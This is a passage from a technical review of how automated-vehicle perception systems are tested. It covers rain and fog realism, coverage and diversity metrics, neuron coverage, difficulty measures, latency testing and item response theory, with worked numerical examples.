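1. Compare the drops at each point with natural rain of similar intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from Zhengzhou, China. The result is a realism score of up to 1.
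2. Average the intensities along the path, giving more weight to points with realistic drops. If one point has 6 mm/h and a score of 0.6, and another has 12 mm/h and a score of 0.3, the result is 8 mm/h instead of the plain average of 9.
3. Calculate an uncertainty from how much the intensity varies along the path, and widen it if the drops are unrealistic.
4. Place a dummy 20 m from a lidar and compare the number and brightness of the points on it with data from natural rain. If they fall outside the natural range, widen the uncertainty again.

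The same setting gave very different results on paths less than 2.4 m apart:

| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent natural rain (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

So this "drizzle" corresponds to 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h, far more than natural drizzle. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, where the rain is steadier and the lidar data is closer to data from natural rain. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded too many points on the dummy there.

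The uncertainties are less precise than they look because they depend partly on how strongly Xia and colleagues chose to penalize unrealistic drops and lidar data, so "11.5 ± 0.31" is not an ordinary confidence interval. The realism scores of the two recommended paths are below 0.5, and the rain values for path VI are interpolated from its neighbours. The natural samples only go up to 20 mm/h, so they cannot validate the heaviest rain in the standing-water example, which is 50 mm/h.

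Computer simulations need a similar check. A program set to 10 mm/h may still produce the wrong drops or weaken lidar echoes too little.

### Real and simulated snow, fog and misalignment

Wang and colleagues compared computer-simulated problems with real ones. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two 4D radars, recording snow, fog, strong light, tunnels and misaligned sensors. They then used four published programs to add similar problems to clean recordings. Detectors trained on clean data produced these average precision scores for cars:

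| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Misalignment | 40.2 | 3.7–6.8 | 15.8 | 38.8 |

The ranges cover the different programs. The camera ranges for snow and fog leave out *Robo3D* (2023), which is a lidar benchmark. Its camera score was 38.8 in every condition, presumably because it doesn't alter images.

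The lidar detector scored much lower on simulated snow than on real snow, but much of this gap probably comes from the two tests using different scenes. The detector scored exactly 33.2 on several simulated conditions, including both levels of snow from *MultiCorrupt* (2024), and this is probably its score on unaltered lidar data. If so, it did worse on those scenes without any snow than on the real snowy ones.

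The fog result is more convincing. Simulated fog lowered the camera detector's score from about 39 to between 23 and 31, but its score in real fog was only 8. The lidar detector did fairly well on the real foggy scenes, so they don't seem to have been unusually hard in general. The simulated fog was probably too easy for the camera.

Simulated misalignment seems to test the wrong thing, because the programs rotate and shift the lidar points but probably leave the labels in place. A lidar-only detector would then get no credit for correctly finding a shifted car, even though misalignment between camera and lidar shouldn't affect it. The camera detector still scores 38.8 because the camera images don't change.

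Another surprising result is that detectors using only radar scored much lower in real fog than in light snow. With one radar, they scored 9.0 in fog and 32.6 in snow, and with the other, 2.7 and 25.1. Differences between the scenes may explain the gap, but it is a reason to check the assumption that fog leaves radar data unchanged.

How well a simulation matches reality also depends on the detector. After training on the real bad-weather recordings, the camera detector scored 21.5 in real fog and between 18.9 and 20.0 in fog from the three programs that alter images. The simulated fog had not changed, but the scores were now close to the score in real fog. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to repeat the comparison with real fog.

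## Measuring coverage and diversity

Coverage is the share of declared conditions that a test set contains, so it depends on which conditions testers declare. The simplest method divides the ODD into cells, one for each combination of parameter levels, and counts the cells with at least one test. The standing-water example has five parameters with four levels each, which makes 1,024 cells. Tests in 512 different cells would give 50% coverage.

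*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh et al., 2025) cites two requirements for a coverage measure: it should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven has no upper limit, so it can't be expressed as a percentage of a total. The share of cells (combinations of parameter levels) tested is a percentage, but reaching 100% soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. Fifteen parameters with four levels each give about 1.07 billion cells, which would take a thousand computers, each running one test a minute, about two years to fill.

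The levels are also coarse. The example includes water 8 cm and 20 cm deep, but the right decision changes at the car's limit of 10 cm, so even all 1,024 tests would leave out the depths at which it changes. Doubling the number of levels would raise the number of cells to 32,768.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing sets a more modest goal. The tests must include every combination of levels for any *t* parameters, where *t* is usually small. With *k* parameters of *v* levels each, the number of these *t*-way combinations is

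C(k, t) × v^t

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters from *k*. In the standing-water example there are 10 pairs of parameters, each with 16 pairs of levels, or 160 in total. One test contains 10 of them, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 tests. These 16 are enough:

| Depth | 25% of lane | 50% of lane | 75% of lane | 100% of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | daylight, no rain, 20 km/h | low sun, 10 mm/h, 65 km/h | lit night, 50 mm/h, 35 km/h | unlit night, 2 mm/h, 50 km/h |
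| 8 cm | low sun, 2 mm/h, 35 km/h | daylight, 50 mm/h, 50 km/h | unlit night, 10 mm/h, 20 km/h | lit night, no rain, 65 km/h |
| 20 cm | lit night, 10 mm/h, 50 km/h | unlit night, no rain, 35 km/h | daylight, 2 mm/h, 65 km/h | low sun, 50 mm/h, 20 km/h |
| 50 cm | unlit night, 50 mm/h, 65 km/h | lit night, 2 mm/h, 20 km/h | low sun, no rain, 50 km/h | daylight, 10 mm/h, 35 km/h |

The heaviest rain, for example, occurs once in each kind of light and once at each speed. Coverage falls quickly for larger combinations:

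| Parameters combined | Possible combinations | Covered by the 16 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 160 (100%) |
| 3 | 640 | 160 (25%) |
| 4 | 1,280 | 80 (6.3%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 (1.6%) |

Testing pairs of parameter values is enough to find every failure if each failure depends on at most two parameters and nothing else in the test hides it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. Because that figure includes combinations of three and four, it gives weaker support for testing pairs alone. The paper recommends adding random tests because some faults need larger combinations. It is also unclear how well the figure applies to neural networks. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that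 other researchers have criticized the use of combinatorial coverage in deep learning.

Suppose a detector misses all standing water on unlit roads in the heaviest rain. One of the 16 tests combines these two conditions, but its water covers only a quarter of the lane. A car that never detected the water could pass if it happened to drive on the clear side. If testers judge only the car's behaviour, they also need deep water across at least half the lane, so exposing the failure depends on a combination of four parameters. Covering all three-way combinations takes 64 tests and covering all four-way combinations takes 256, which is still practical in most simulators.

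Impossible combinations should not lower a test set's coverage, so *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in the set. On an evenly sloping road, water 20 or 50 cm deep always covers the whole lane. This rules out six pairs of depth and lane share, leaving 154 valid pairs, and makes six of the 16 tests impossible. Deleting those tests would leave 54 valid pairs untested, reducing coverage to 100 of 154, or 65%.

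A new set would need at least 22 tests. Each of the two deep levels must appear in all four kinds of light, always with the whole lane flooded, which takes eight tests. The two shallow levels need one full-lane test each, and the three narrower widths need four tests each. So ruling out combinations can increase the number of tests.

Experts can also limit the count to the combinations they consider important, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes as "k-projection coverage". *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares two datasets by the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. If a test set contains all 160 pairs and the training data contain 120 of them, the difference is 25%, and testers know which 40 pairs are missing from the training data.

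### Completeness and representativeness

A test set is complete if it includes every declared condition, and representative if conditions appear in it as often as they do in use. The 16 tests are complete for pairs of conditions but far from representative, since 25% have the heaviest rain, compared with the 2% of real encounters assumed earlier.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the mix of test data affects measured accuracy, using a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while one with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and the classifier's accuracy on that mix is 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their cat and dog results in that ratio.

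Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial testing cannot give valid accuracy figures without information about real-world frequencies. This is right for an overall failure rate, but a representative test set contains too few rare hazards to study them well. Out of 1,000 representative standing-water tests, only about 20 would have the heaviest rain. Testers can instead run enough tests in every condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs, but these frequencies are hardest to measure for rare conditions.

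### Coverage of the ODD and of the data

Many developers collect scenarios from recorded traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes two types of coverage for such collections. Type I is the share of the ODD's relevant aspects that the scenarios cover, and Type II is the share of the recorded data that they cover.

For Type I, they give each scenario a category, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck". The formula is

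coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, *n* is the number testers require for each pairing of tag and category, and the sum runs over every pairing. If *n* is 10, four cut-ins with a truck contribute 0.4 to the sum and four hundred contribute only 1, so a surplus of common scenarios cannot make up for missing rare ones.

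The simplest measure for Type II is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Other versions count road users instead of moments, or check whether each road user is part of a scenario while it is nearby.

De Gelder and colleagues tested these measures on more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, using 18 tags and 10 categories. Every pairing appeared at least 10 times, so Type I coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. But only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any of the categories. In the rest, the car had no other vehicle around it, or none that matched a category's description. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" raised Type II coverage to 100%. This filled the gap in the list, but it also shows how easily a broad category, such as "anything else", can raise the score.

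In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) adapt Type I coverage to the training data of a driving planner. If a type of scene appears *c* times and developers want *n* examples, its coverage is min(n, c)/n. They multiply this by (1 − complexity) because complex scenes probably need more examples, and they report that the result correlates with the planner's performance.

### How far a test set is from the road

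Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure representativeness as a distance between two distributions. Their main measure is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

Here πₖ is the share of tests in category *k*, and θₖ is that category's share of real driving. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the tests and real driving have no category in common. If heavy rain makes up 25% of the tests and 2% of real driving, the distance is at least 0.23.

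Nobody knows the road's true shares, so they combine a prior belief with observations. The estimate for a category is

(n₀ × y + k) / (n₀ + n)

where *y* is the share that experts expect, n₀ is the weight of their opinion, and *k* of the *n* observations fall in the category. Suppose experts expect 2% heavy rain, and 5 of 100 recorded encounters have it. The estimate is 4.9% if the experts' opinion counts as much as 5 observations, and 4.5% if it counts as much as 20. Repeating the calculation for a range of weights gives an interval for the distance.

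This interval reflects uncertainty about how much weight to give expert opinion, but not chance variation in a small sample. Five cases in 100 are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11%.

The paper's worked example, which has 1,600 tests in 32 categories, seems to compare the test set largely with itself. The reported distance is 0.001 to 0.005, an almost perfect match. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately oversampled difficult conditions, raising the share of adverse weather from 30% to about 38%, so the distance from their assumed road frequencies must be at least 0.08. The reported distance also grows almost exactly in proportion to the weight of the prior, as it would if the "road" observations had the same proportions as the tests.

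Wiesbrock proposes a way to specify the road's distribution. Specifying it directly would take 1,023 separate probabilities in the standing-water example, since the last one follows from the others. Wiesbrock's method instead starts with the frequency of each level of each parameter, which takes only 15 numbers. Experts then write functions to describe dependencies, such as deeper water in heavier rain, and an algorithm calculates the full distribution. Testers draw scenarios from it at random. The model should divide conditions finely enough that the failure rate is the same throughout each class, although Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically.

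### Traffic as a graph

A table of parameters works poorly when the number of road users varies. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each road user as a node and connects nodes with relations such as "following", "neighbour" and "opposite". It defines 18 small patterns, including platoons and cut-ins, and searches for them in larger traffic scenes.

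One study compared 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset with 2,050 scenes from CARLA. The patterns it examined accounted for 62% of the nodes overall. A "cut-out" at an intersection, in which a vehicle moves out of the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple car-following was more common in CARLA (42.3%) than in the real scenes (31.8%).

Gaps also appeared within patterns that both datasets contained. In one such pattern, the CARLA data had very few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s. A developer could use these results to decide which traffic to simulate next. But the graphs contain no weather, light or sensor data, so two scenes with the same graph may produce very different camera images.

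### Diversity in a learned feature space

Scenarios can differ in ways that no parameter describes. To compare them, testers can pass images through a neural network that converts each one into a list of numbers, called features. Images that the network treats as similar have features that are close together.

In 2020, Naeem and colleagues introduced two measures for comparing generated images with real ones. Both use a sphere around each real image that reaches as far as its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated image. Density is the average number of spheres that each generated image falls into, divided by *k*.

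Suppose images have only one feature, four real images have the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, and *k* is 1. The spheres around them run from 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 6 and 4 to 12. Generated images at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 all fall into the first two, so coverage is 50% and density is 2. Density is high because the generated images lie where real ones are crowded together. A generator that produces only common scenes can therefore score well on density and poorly on coverage.

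The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, needs no real images for comparison. It starts with a table of similarities between every two images, where 1 means identical. After dividing the table by the number of images, the program calculates its eigenvalues λ and then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The result is roughly the number of different images in the set. Four identical images score 1, four completely different ones score 4, and two pairs of duplicates score 2. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. The 299 fog scenes with the same grey car would score close to 1.

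These scores depend on which differences the network represents. A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond strongly to a change of background but barely to thin fog. Badly distorted images can also produce a high Vendi score, so testers have to check plausibility separately.

Comparing scenario parameters directly takes less computation, but the 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues notes that it ignores whether a difference affects what the car should do. Raising the water level from 8 to 12 cm can change the right decision from driving to stopping, while raising it from 20 to 50 cm cannot. Comparing the paths of road users captures more of how they interact, but the result may depend on movements long before the dangerous moment.

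### Neuron coverage and surprise

Other measures use the internal activations of the network under test. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where a line of code that no test runs may contain an undetected bug. But an active neuron does not show that the network used it correctly, and one neuron may respond to many different inputs.

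In 2017, Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors by searching for inputs that both activated more neurons and made several similar networks disagree. The search for disagreement may explain much of this success. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether increasing neuron coverage helps find defects. They found that it led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a more biased mix of predictions.

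Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how much a network's activity on a new input differs from its activity on the training data. One version takes the distance from the new input to the nearest training example of the predicted class and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. If the distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. If they are 6 and 4, it is 1.5, and the input is further from the training example than that example is from another class.

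Kim and colleagues found that networks made more errors on surprising inputs, and that retraining on inputs with varied levels of surprise could improve accuracy. This evidence of a link with faults is stronger than the evidence for neuron coverage. Surprise coverage counts how many levels of surprise a test set includes. However, Weiss and Tonella confirmed in a 2022 study of 32,200 trained models that much simpler scores, based on the network's confidence in its answer, were better at picking out misclassified inputs than either neuron coverage or surprise coverage.

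Most of this evidence concerns classifiers that give one answer per input. The results may not apply to detectors, which may report some objects correctly and miss others in the same image. Wiesbrock accepts that measures of a network's internal activity can point to systematic errors, but argues that they cannot establish how well the network works in its intended environment.

### Near mid-air collisions

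The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show that the data for an AI system are both complete and representative of its operational design domain (ODD). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for showing this and tries the first half of it on simulated near mid-air collisions. The data come from two neural networks, one that recommends vertical evasive manoeuvres and one that recommends horizontal ones. The networks take positions and speeds as inputs, not camera images.

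The procedure checks representativeness first. For each input, developers choose a target distribution, preferably from real data, and divide the range into bins. Every bin must contain data. They then compare the target share P of each bin with its share Q in the data, using two measures:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ P log(P/Q). It is especially sensitive to bins that should contain data but are almost empty.
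- Cramér's V is the square root of χ²/n, where χ² adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

Stefani and colleagues first tried an ordinary chi-squared test, but with 1.97 million rows of data, even tiny deviations were statistically significant. Many rows probably come from the same simulated encounter, so they are not independent. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size. The suggested limits for a "good" match are 0.15 for KL divergence and 0.20 for V.

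| Input | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical system: relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Vertical system: own climb rate | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Vertical system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal system: distance | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal system: bearing | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Horizontal system: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
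| Horizontal system: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Four of the eight inputs fail. Stefani and colleagues attribute some of the high KL values to empty bins, but fewer than 1% of the bins for bearing are empty, which would add only about 0.1 to its KL divergence of 1.12. Most of that divergence must come from bins that contain data in the wrong proportions.

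The target may be wrong instead of the data. Relative altitude fails because most of the simulated aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, but the target spreads them across 2,800 feet in either direction. Aircraft about to collide should be at similar altitudes. Stefani and colleagues chose the targets from expert judgement and acknowledge that real flight data would be better.

The procedure checks completeness second, because the new data needed to correct the proportions would change the mix of combinations. But adding data cannot remove a combination that is already present, so a dataset that had already passed the completeness check would still pass. The greater risk is that adding rare combinations to complete the set can make it less representative, so the procedure has to check representativeness again afterwards.

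The August 2026 study describes the completeness check but does not carry it out. Its companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), criticizes a sampling-based approach because it provides coverage only "in expectation", whereas EASA's wording implies an exhaustive guarantee.

### A drone in a mine

*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) tests a drone in a simulated copy of a mine under five yes-or-no conditions: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether an obstacle blocks the path, whether a waypoint is near a wall, whether the mine is dark and whether a person is present. These give 32 possible situations, few enough to count each one. The program generates situations at random, marks each one it has tested and checks that the drone does not collide and that it slows down near people.

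Random selection repeats many combinations, so filling all 32 cells takes about 130 runs on average. Six well-chosen tests would cover every pair of values. Proma and colleagues do not report a final coverage percentage. They deliberately introduced three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, and each one led to a safety violation. In darkness, the drone hit a bar even without an added fault.

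A follow-up, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), tested whether concentrating on risky situations finds more faults. The program uses expert rules to score each situation's risk and tests only those above 0.7. Proma put five faults into the drone's control software and ran each version 10 times with risky situations and 10 times with random ones. Risky situations exposed the fault in 48 of 50 runs (96%), compared with 12 of 50 (24%) for random ones.

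The difference is large, but it may not come entirely from the faults. The high-risk situations include poor light and narrow tunnels, and the earlier drone had crashed in the dark with its normal software. Proma reports no runs of the normal software in the same situations, so some of the 48 failures might have happened anyway. Testing only high-risk situations also reduces coverage, because it would miss a fault that appears only in a wide, well-lit tunnel.

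### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to coverage is that it counts only the factors testers listed. Mud, ripples and floating leaves are not among the parameters for the standing-water tests, so testers could reach 100% coverage with clear, still water in all 1,024 tests.

Automatic labelling does not solve this. *SCOUT*, by Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), predicts which of 68 listed types of traffic conflict a scene contains, using features that the car's perception system has already computed. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.80, and it takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model used to train it. But it cannot identify types of conflict that are not on the list. If the perception system fails to detect a motorcyclist, the features may also lack the information needed to label the conflict.

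Type II coverage can reveal missing categories, because recorded moments that fit no existing category remain uncovered. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes another method, which estimates how much remains unseen. It measures how much of the parameter space the recorded scenarios fill, fits a curve to the growth in that coverage and extrapolates to a maximum. The estimate depends on the chosen curve, and coverage reaches 100% only with infinite data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp also cite work by Hauer and colleagues that estimates the number of scenario types that testing has missed.

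Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. A common estimate of the minimum number unseen is

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The expert workshops on Hamburg traffic give a rough illustration, since 107 of their 122 triggering conditions appeared in only one scene. Even if the other 15 all appeared in exactly two, the formula suggests that at least 380 more remained to be found. The true number could be very different, since the groups of experts varied and may have described the same condition in different words.

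These estimates also depend on where the data come from. The German motorway recordings contain only cars and trucks, so Type II coverage can reach 100% without including any pedestrians.

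## Measuring difficulty and searching for failures

A test set can cover every declared condition and still be too easy to reveal a perception system's failures. Testers therefore also measure difficulty, or how likely a scene is to make the system err. A program can then search for difficult scenes instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. Neither task has a standard method. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier reviews of scenario generation all noted the lack of standard measures of scenario quality.

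### Hard to detect or dangerous in traffic

An object is hard to detect if it is small, partly hidden, close in colour to its background or unlike anything in the training data. Whether it is dangerous depends on where the road users are and how they move. The usual measure of danger is the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. When a car is catching up with the vehicle ahead,

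time to collision = gap / (speed of the car − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Testers usually report the lowest value in the scenario. They often also report the minimum distance, because two cars driving 5 m apart at 30 m/s are not on course to collide, yet the driver behind would have almost no time to react if the car ahead braked.

A scene can be hard for perception and harmless in traffic, or the other way round:

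| Scene | Detection | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| White van stopped 15 m ahead in daylight, car at 10 m/s | easy | 1.5 s |
| Grey car 50 m ahead in fog with 50 m visibility, both at 14 m/s | hard | none, the gap stays the same |
| Grey car stopped 50 m ahead in the same fog, car at 14 m/s | hard | 3.6 s |

A search for short times to collision would pick the van, which almost any detector will find. A search for detector errors would pick both cars in the fog, although one poses no immediate danger.

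Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *AgentDrive*, define difficulty by how close a scenario comes to a collision. They used language models to write 300,000 driving scenarios, and their prompts asked for a minimum time to collision of 4.0 seconds in easy scenarios, 2.5 in medium ones and 1.5 in hard ones. After simulating the traffic, they labelled a run unsafe if the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds, the car crashed or it ran a red light. A scenario may not match the time requested in the prompt, so testers should check the times that occurred in simulation. The scenarios also describe fog but include no camera images, so one labelled hard may be easy for a perception system.

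Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, instead define difficulty by how well a detector performs on an image. They wanted a car to save energy by running smaller networks in easy scenes. To label their training images, they ran one camera detector on all of them, sorted the images by detection score and split them into equal groups. The labels don't show whether anything in the image is on a collision course. They are also relative, so with four groups, a quarter of the images will count as the hardest however well the detector does.

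A crash doesn't necessarily make a scenario useful, because it may be unavoidable. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues work out every path the car could take on a grid with 0.5 m spacing. They then measure the number of safe paths, the share of paths that end in a collision, the average and minimum steering and braking the safe paths require, and how narrow they are. Their generator, which makes another vehicle drive towards the car, produced about 240 scenarios an hour, with up to 80 crashes. An ideal car could have avoided more than 90% of these crashes by acting 2 seconds earlier. A perception test could use the last moment at which a safe path exists as the deadline for detecting the hazard.

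### Measures tied to one model

The most direct way to measure difficulty is to run the system under test and see how badly it does. The simplest measure is whether the system misses the hazard, but this gives only a yes or no. The loss, a number that networks are trained to minimize, shows how close the system came to failing. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct answer, which is 0.1 if the confidence is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%.

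Difficulty measures that depend on a particular network change whenever engineers retrain it, and they make comparisons between networks unfair. Suppose two detectors each miss a random 10% of pedestrians, independently of each other. If testers build a "hard" test set from the first detector's misses, the first detector will find none of the pedestrians in it and the second will find 90%, even though the two are equally good overall.

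Latency, the time a system takes to process a frame, is also specific to the model tested, and accuracy scores usually don't include it. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary-looking changes to a lidar scan could slow down the detectors used in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. They added random points beside each object, added copies of objects 3 m from the originals, or moved objects closer together.

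Extra objects slowed Autoware's detector, CenterPoint, by 11.5 milliseconds on average but had almost no effect on Apollo's, PointPillars. Random points slowed PointPillars by up to 6.2 milliseconds and CenterPoint by up to 3.9. These delays are dangerous mainly because a system that receives ten scans per second has 100 milliseconds to process each one, and skips scans when it falls behind. The extra distance travelled is small, since a car at 15 m/s covers only 17 cm in 11.5 milliseconds.

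Pham and colleagues then ran Autoware in a simulator. In the original scenario, the car changed lanes and reached its destination 60 m away in 30 seconds. After they added four vehicles in the neighbouring lane, the car stopped and never moved off, even when it could have changed lanes safely. The share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, while detection accuracy stayed about the same. They traced the freeze to skipped scans, which made the tracker lose vehicles and start tracking them again without their history. This led to poor predictions and constant replanning. The added vehicles also made the lane change harder, so a run with the same traffic on a faster computer would show more clearly how much latency contributed.

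### Measures that apply to any model

Testers can measure difficulty from the scene itself, so that the result doesn't depend on one detector. For a camera, they can calculate how much of an object is in view and how strongly it contrasts with its background through fog. For lidar, they can count the points on the object. The count falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car with 400 points at 10 m has about 25 at 40 m.

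Human performance can also be used to measure difficulty. *How hard can it be?* (2017) relies on evidence that people take longer to find something in an image when the search is harder. It provides difficulty scores based on human assessments for a standard collection of photographs, and trains a model to predict the difficulty of new ones. But people may instantly find an object that returns too few lidar points for any detector, or overlook one that a detector finds.

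Testers can also run several detectors and record what share of them miss the object. If eight out of ten miss it, the cause is probably not a quirk of one network, but it may be a blind spot they share, particularly if they were trained on the same dataset. For example, every detector trained only on upright lorries can miss an overturned one, even if it is large, close and covered in lidar points. That scene would count as easy by both visibility and point count.

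### Recall plotted against severity

A single score for "fog" depends on how thick the fog was. Testers learn more by adding fog of several densities to the same scenes and calculating recall for each. These numbers are illustrative:

| Visibility | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 95% | 90% |
| 150 m | 93% | 89% |
| 100 m | 85% | 86% |
| 50 m | 40% | 70% |
| 30 m | 10% | 35% |

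B has the higher average recall over the five levels, 74% against 65%, but the average doesn't show that A would meet a requirement of 90% recall down to a visibility of 150 m, and B only at 300 m. The developer of A could limit the ODD to visibilities of at least 150 m, provided the car can detect when the fog gets thicker than that.

The scenes have to be the same at every fog level, or a change in traffic could look like an effect of the fog. Small samples make the curve unreliable. With 100 independent pedestrians, a recall of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the difference between A and B at 100 m could easily be due to chance.

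### Item response theory

Testers often have results for different systems on different scenes. A plain average then rewards whichever system had the easier test. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. For perception, the students are models and the questions are scenes. A common version gives the probability of success as

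P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the scene's difficulty and a is the scene's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time in a scene with a difficulty of 0, and 27% of the time in one with a difficulty of 2. If a is 3, these figures become 95% and 5%. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

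A program estimates θ, a and b from a table of which models succeeded in which scenes, adjusting every value until the formula fits the table as well as possible. A scene in which only the strongest models succeed gets a high difficulty, and succeeding there raises a model's estimated ability more than succeeding in an easy scene.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulates ten driving systems in six environments, from a sunny suburb (difficulty −1.5) to a snowy intersection (difficulty 1.0). A mediocre system with an ability of −0.3 drives only in the three easiest environments, and the best system, with an ability of 2.0, drives only in the three hardest. If the discrimination parameter a is 1, the mediocre system succeeds 77% of the time in the suburb, and the best system succeeds 73% of the time at the intersection. Ranking all ten systems by average success rate put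 the best system second, while item response theory (IRT) recovered the correct order. But Kang generated the results with the same formula that IRT then fitted, so the experiment does not show how well the formula describes real driving systems.

IRT also needs overlapping tests. If one group of systems drives only in sunshine and another only in snow, there is no way to tell whether the second group is worse or snow is harder. At least some systems have to drive in both.

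Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*, applied item response theory (IRT) to the results of 91 image classifiers on the same photographs. Ranking the classifiers by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. IRT was more useful for choosing test images. The 10 images with the highest discrimination ranked the models much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. These images were chosen using results from the same 91 models, so they might be less useful for ranking new ones. Images that were far too easy or too hard did not help rank the models.

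A safety case that limits how often a car may miss a pedestrian needs the miss rate itself, which ability does not measure. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. A single ability value also describes sensors poorly, since a radar detector may be weak in clear weather and strong in fog. Ramachandran and colleagues report that versions with several abilities per model fitted their data better in early tests.

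### Hard scenes and badly rendered ones

A detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because of fog, or because the pedestrian has no shadow and looks pasted in. Every measure based on detector errors counts both kinds of miss as difficulty, so a search for difficult scenes can find the simulator's least realistic images.

The simplest check is to run the same scenes without the hazard, as in Zhu's method. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in simulated fog, 20% in the same simulated scenes without fog, and 5% in similar real recordings in clear weather. Most of the misses are then not caused by fog, and the gap between 20% and 5% probably comes from the rendering or the labels.

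Testers can examine individual failures in several ways:

- They can thin the fog step by step. A pedestrian who becomes detectable as visibility improves was probably hard to see, while one who stays undetected in clear air needs a closer look.
- They can render the scene again with a different simulator or a different pedestrian model. If the detector now succeeds, the original image may have been at fault.
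- They can run a detector with different training data, as the RadEdit study did with its second set of medical models.
- They can ask a person to check that the pedestrian is in the image and the box is in the right place.

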